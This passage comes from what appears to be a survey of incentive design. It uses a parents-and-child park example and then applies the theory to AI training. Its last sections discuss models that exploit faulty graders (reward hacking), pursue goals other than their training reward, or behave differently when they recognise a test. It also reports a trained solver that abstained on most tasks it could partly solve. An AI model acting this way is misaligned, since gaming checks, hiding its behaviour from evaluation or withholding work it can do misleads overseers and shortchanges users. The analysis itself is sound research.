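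This study assumes less than the work on threshold shaping. The principal needs to know its own values and be able to check whether a program works, but it doesn't need to know what the models prefer or how they will respond. The logit formula wouldn't have predicted their response, because the training had no penalty for moving away from the reference model. Assuming a perfect planner wouldn't have predicted it either. In another run, the researchers trained a solver alone with a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0.1 for abstaining. A perfect planner would attempt any task it had more than a 10% chance of solving. The solver learned to abstain on 97.5% of the held-out tasks, although forced answers from the controller's solver suggest that a model of this kind can solve about 40% of them.

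### Whether "incentive" is the right word

Parents who promise twice as much may have to pay twice as much, but a language model's reward is a number in a program, and doubling it requires no extra payment. Wang and colleagues' comparison of their limits on rewards to limited liability in contract theory is weak. Limited liability makes contracts more expensive, whereas a ban on negative rewards has no effect by itself in the logit formula, because only differences between rewards matter and the designer can add any constant without paying for it. The cap protects the user from bad text, and is closer to a limit on the distance between old and new rewards than to a budget.

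A language model in these studies also has no offer to accept or refuse. The designer doesn't need to make a credible promise, because training changes the model whether or not the model has information about the reward. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivized" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely, not that the model reasons about rewards. The next section discusses whether a trained model comes to pursue its training reward.

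The designer still has to choose a reward for the behaviour it produces, not for how well it describes what the designer wants. The word "incentive" adds little for steering a model as it writes, because the designer's own program calculates both the reward and the response. It fits the solver and auditor better, because each one's rewards change what the other learns to do, and the designer can find out how only by training them. Training is the scarce resource in that case. Each trial of a reward profile took 150 training steps, and the controller had 80 trials.

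## When the known rewards are slightly wrong

The designer of the solver and auditor did not know what either model would respond to and had to find good rewards by trial. In the basic problem, the principal knows all the agent's rewards exactly. Most principals know them only approximately. Parents, for example, may know roughly how much their child likes the park, and need to know how much extra to pay in case their estimate is slightly off.

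### How much margin an error requires

Suppose the principal's estimate of each reward is off by at most η. Over infinitely many steps, the discounted errors can add up to η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the principal overestimates the target action's value by this amount and underestimates an alternative's value by the same amount, so the true gap between them is 2η/(1 − γ) smaller than the estimated gap. If the target action beats every other action by at least 2η/(1 − γ) under the estimated rewards, it is still optimal under the true ones.

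In the school example, an error of 0.1 requires a margin of 0.4. Without a margin, the parents pay the child 1 for leaving the park. They have to raise the payment by twice the margin, to 1.8, because a child who stays one more step can still collect it then, at half its value. The expected payment rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

The general bound is cautious because it allows for the largest possible error at every step of both plans. The parents can calculate the true worst case directly. If staying is worth 2.1 per step, staying forever is worth 4.2. If leaving and being home are each worth only 1.9, going home is worth 1.9 + ½·1.9 = 2.85. A payment of 1.35 covers the difference, assuming the parents are sure that the child gets nothing after the walk ends.

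The same calculation works for any fixed target. The gap between the target action and another action is a weighted sum of rewards, and the worst error in that sum is η times the total size of the weights. In the park, the gap between leaving now and staying one more step is

½ × (reward for leaving + payment) + ¼ × (reward at Home) − (reward for staying)

The weights have a total size of 1.75, so an error of 0.1 in each reward can shrink the gap by at most 0.175, which is less than half the general margin. The principal can set a separate margin for each comparison this way, and the program for finding the cheapest incentives remains linear.

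| What the parents allow for | Payment for leaving the park | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 1 | 0.5 |
| An error of 0.1 in the reward for each place | 1.15 | 0.575 |
| An error of 0.1 in the reward for each action | 1.35 | 0.675 |
| The general margin of 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Errors in the rewards for places do less harm because the child gets the park's reward whether it then stays or leaves, so part of the error cancels. Zhang and Parkes use this to show that, for rewards on states, a margin of ε protects against errors of up to ε(1 − γ)/(2γ). The margin of 0.01 in their simulated walks home therefore protects against errors of only about 0.002. The child's reward for the park was between 0.5 and 1.5 in most of these simulations, so this margin breaks ties but does little to protect against a bad estimate.

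### Why the cheapest incentives are the most fragile

Compensating payments cost as little as possible because they leave the agent exactly indifferent, so any error in the wrong direction breaks the design. If the child values staying at 2.01 instead of 2, a payment of 1 for leaving has no effect, and the parents' value is −1 instead of 0.5. If errors are equally likely in either direction, the payment fails half the time. A design that relies on ten such payments, with independent errors, works as intended about one time in a thousand.

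Paying too much does less damage than paying too little. Suppose the payment the child needs is equally likely to be anything from 0.65 to 1.35, and the parents measure money and behaviour in the same units. A payment of 1 works half the time and leaves them with an average of −0.5 after payments. A payment of 1.35 always works and leaves them with about −0.18. The parents should pay the higher amount, even though it is usually more than the child needs.

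Margins become expensive when the agent is patient. A principal who adds m to the payment for every target action creates a margin of at least m in every state, at an extra expected cost of m/(1 − γ). For the general margin, this cost is 2η/(1 − γ)². If η = 0.01, that is 0.08 at a discount factor of 0.5, but 200 at 0.99. Few problems need nearly this much, so a principal with a patient agent has good reason to calculate the exact margins. If the principal can impose fines, a wider margin costs nothing, because a perfect planner never incurs the larger fine.

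A principal with a fixed budget may have to give up on inducing some behaviours. Parents with a budget of 0.6 can get the child out of the park if they know the child's rewards exactly, but they can't guarantee it if each reward might be off by 0.1.

### Learning the rewards from the agent's responses

If the error is too large for an affordable margin to cover, the principal has to learn more about the agent. Asking may not help, because people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences. Zhang and Parkes instead learn from what the agent does when the incentives change:

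1. Guess a set of rewards that fits everything the agent has done so far.
2. Offer incentives that would produce the target, with a margin, if the guess were right.
3. Stop if the agent follows the target.
4. Otherwise, rule out all rewards that don't fit the agent's response, and guess again.

Suppose the parents know only that the child stays in the park, and can offer a bonus at home. They guess that the park is worth 1.5 per step and home is worth 2. A bonus of 1 would then make the child indifferent, so they offer 1.5. The child stays, which rules out every guess under which 1.5 would have been enough. Their next guess is 2 for the park and 1.5 for home, so they offer 3, and the child leaves. They still don't know what the park or home is worth to the child, but they know that a bonus of 3 works. Its expected payment is 0.75, compared with 0.5 if they had known the rewards.

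The margin limits how many guesses the principal needs. When an offer fails, the principal can rule out the guess and all rewards close to it, since the offer would have worked for those too. If the principal always guesses the centre of the remaining possibilities, each failure rules out at least 37% of them by volume. For 16 states, rewards of at most 4, a discount factor of 0.7 and a margin of 0.01, the bound is about 260 rounds.

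In practice, the method needs far fewer rounds. In a simulation where an advertiser wanted a publisher to rearrange its links, Zhang and Parkes needed about 10 rounds on average with up to 100 states. They also tested a version with no target policy on the walk home. There the principal can't stop at the first success, because the agent's true rewards might allow something better. The best way of choosing guesses was to pick rewards far from the edge of the remaining region and offer incentives with as wide a margin as possible. This still took fewer than 7 rounds on average, although each average covered only ten random problems.

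A principal who has to learn the agent's rewards still needs a margin. Zhang and colleagues guarantee a result close to the best the principal could get from behaviour that stays optimal for the agent when its rewards shift slightly. A principal who knew the rewards exactly might do better with a design that leaves the agent indifferent, but one who learns through a series of offers may never find that design.

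A method that needs few rounds doesn't necessarily spend little. Reddi and Brunskill (2012), in *Incentive Decision Processes*, minimise the principal's total cost over all rounds, including those spent learning. One of their examples is a landlord who pays the heating bill and offers the tenant money to turn the heating down. If there is only one alternative to the tenant's usual setting, the landlord only has to track the lowest and highest amounts the tenant might require. With ten possible payments, there are at most 55 such ranges, so the landlord can calculate the best offer for each. In simulations with three alternatives, always making the offer with the lowest expected immediate cost was nearly optimal over a few rounds but fell behind over many. Finding the exact price of every alternative first was wasteful when few rounds remained to use the information.

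### Guarantees for learning and paying at once

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies agents who choose an amount, such as how much electricity to use. The principal charges or pays each agent a rate per unit. It doesn't know the agents' costs, but assumes they follow a polynomial with unknown coefficients. Each agent chooses the amount at which its marginal cost balances the rate, so each response gives the principal an equation for the coefficients.

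The method alternates between random rates, which reveal more about the agents, and the rate that looks best under the current estimate. It uses random rates only when it has too little information for the number of rounds so far, so their share of the rounds shrinks. Regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the squared distance between what the agents do and what the principal wants. With probability 1, regret after t rounds is at most proportional to t^(2/3) log t, so the average per round shrinks to zero.

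In a follow-up, Vasileiou and colleagues allow each agent's costs to depend on what the others do. They measure regret by the squared gap between the social cost and its lowest possible value, and improve the rate to √t log t. Because squaring shrinks small gaps, the same result implies a weaker bound of roughly t^(3/4) on the unsquared gap, but the average gap still goes to zero. If the agents' costs fluctuate at random, ordinary estimates are biased. The principal can correct this by repeating some offers three times, without changing the rate.

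These guarantees depend on agents responding smoothly. A small error in the rate changes electricity use by a small amount, whereas a small error in a payment can keep the child in the park forever. The guarantees are also about the long run. In one of the first paper's simulations, the random rates varied too little to be informative, and average regret hardly fell from start to finish.

### Agents that hold out for better offers

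All these methods assume that the agent responds honestly. But a child who would leave the park for 1 might refuse a smaller offer in the hope of getting 2. Suppose the parents offer 1.2 today, and will offer 1.1 tomorrow if the child accepts or 2 if it refuses. Accepting both times gains the child 0.2 today and 0.1 tomorrow. Refusing today and accepting tomorrow gains it 1 tomorrow, which is better even if tomorrow counts for only half as much.

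Reddi and Brunskill prove that this can happen whenever the principal raises its offer after a refusal and lowers it after an acceptance. An agent may have a reason to pretend, but only when there is more than one round.

Zhang and Parkes had already considered such agents in 2008, noting that a simple teaching rule can still produce the target behaviour if the agent is patient enough and the target is within the principal's limits on incentives. The following year, Zhang and colleagues explained why. An agent that prefers any offer to none doesn't want the principal to give up, and a patient one cares so much about future offers that it eventually complies. This argument applies to a principal who cares only about the target behaviour. The child will eventually go home, but may first hold out for the most generous offer the parents can make.

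Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, need the agent to be impatient instead. Their principal waits before using what it learns, so a refusal today has no effect on the next ℓ offers. If the agent's rewards lie between −B and B and it discounts each round by γ, misleading the principal can gain it at most

2Bγ^ℓ/(1 − γ)

With B = 1, the most the agent can gain later by pretending falls to 0.1 with a delay of about 50 rounds if γ = 0.9, or about 760 rounds if γ = 0.99. If honest behaviour is better for the agent today by more than this amount, the agent loses by pretending, so a margin protects against pretending as well as errors in the known rewards.

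Their principal also doesn't see the agent's actions or know either party's reward function, and the agent's preferences vary at random from round to round. Even so, the principal's total loss over T rounds grows only about as fast as √T, compared with what it could earn if it knew everything and the agent considered only the current round.

A principal gains power over a patient agent by being able to credibly stop making offers, and over an impatient agent by being able to wait. Parents who already know the child's rewards to within 0.1 need neither ability. They can offer 1.35 every day, and because the offer never changes, the child gains nothing by refusing.

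### Training rewards and what a model pursues

A designer who trains an AI model writes the training reward and therefore knows it exactly. In the theory, however, R is the reward the agent acts on. Training makes behaviour that scored well more likely but does not copy the reward function into the model, so the model's behaviour can differ from what the designer wanted in several ways.

The model, or a program steering it, can earn a high score without doing what the designer intended, just as a child who gets paid for ringing the doorbell may ring it and go back to the park. In the 2026 steering experiments by Wang and colleagues, pushing harder for a high score from the reward model produced text that GPT-4 usually rated worse than unsteered text. This is consistent with the theory, because an agent that maximises its reward will exploit a faulty grader.

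The results on hidden actions predict when this will happen. If a grader gives the same score to a correct program and to one that merely passes the tests, and the second is easier to write, no reward based on that score, however large, can make an agent prefer to write the correct one. The designer needs a grader that can distinguish between the two.

A model can also fail to maximise the reward it was trained on. In 2026, Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone, and it learned to abstain on nearly every task even though attempting many of them would have earned it more reward. This contradicts the assumption of a perfect planner, and the fault lies in the learning process rather than the grader.

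The hardest case to detect is a model that earns a high reward in training while pursuing something else. Suppose a designer trains a household robot on the parents' objective G until it always walks home by the road. The robot might now pursue G, or it might equally value the road for its own sake. Both lead to the same walk, so even a designer who knows the training reward can't tell them apart, just as the parents couldn't infer a single objective from the older sister's walks.

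A trained model may not pursue its training reward, which undermines every result that predicts the model's behaviour by using that reward as R. A payment calculated from the training reward may be too small or may reward the wrong thing. Adding a margin of 2η/(1 − γ) helps only if the designer has a bound η on the difference between the training reward and what the model pursues, and knowing the training reward doesn't provide one.

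The results about reward functions themselves still hold. If the target behaviour fails Ng and Russell's condition under the training reward, some other behaviour earns more, and a model that gets better at earning reward is likely to find it. A designer can use the condition to reject a bad reward before training, but meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the model will behave well.

In principle, the designer can also still learn from the agent's responses, because this method relies on what the agent does, not on the reward someone wrote for it. The designer could close the road and see where the robot goes. But this works only if the robot behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognised the test and behaved differently would mislead the designer, just as a child would by refusing an offer it would really accept.
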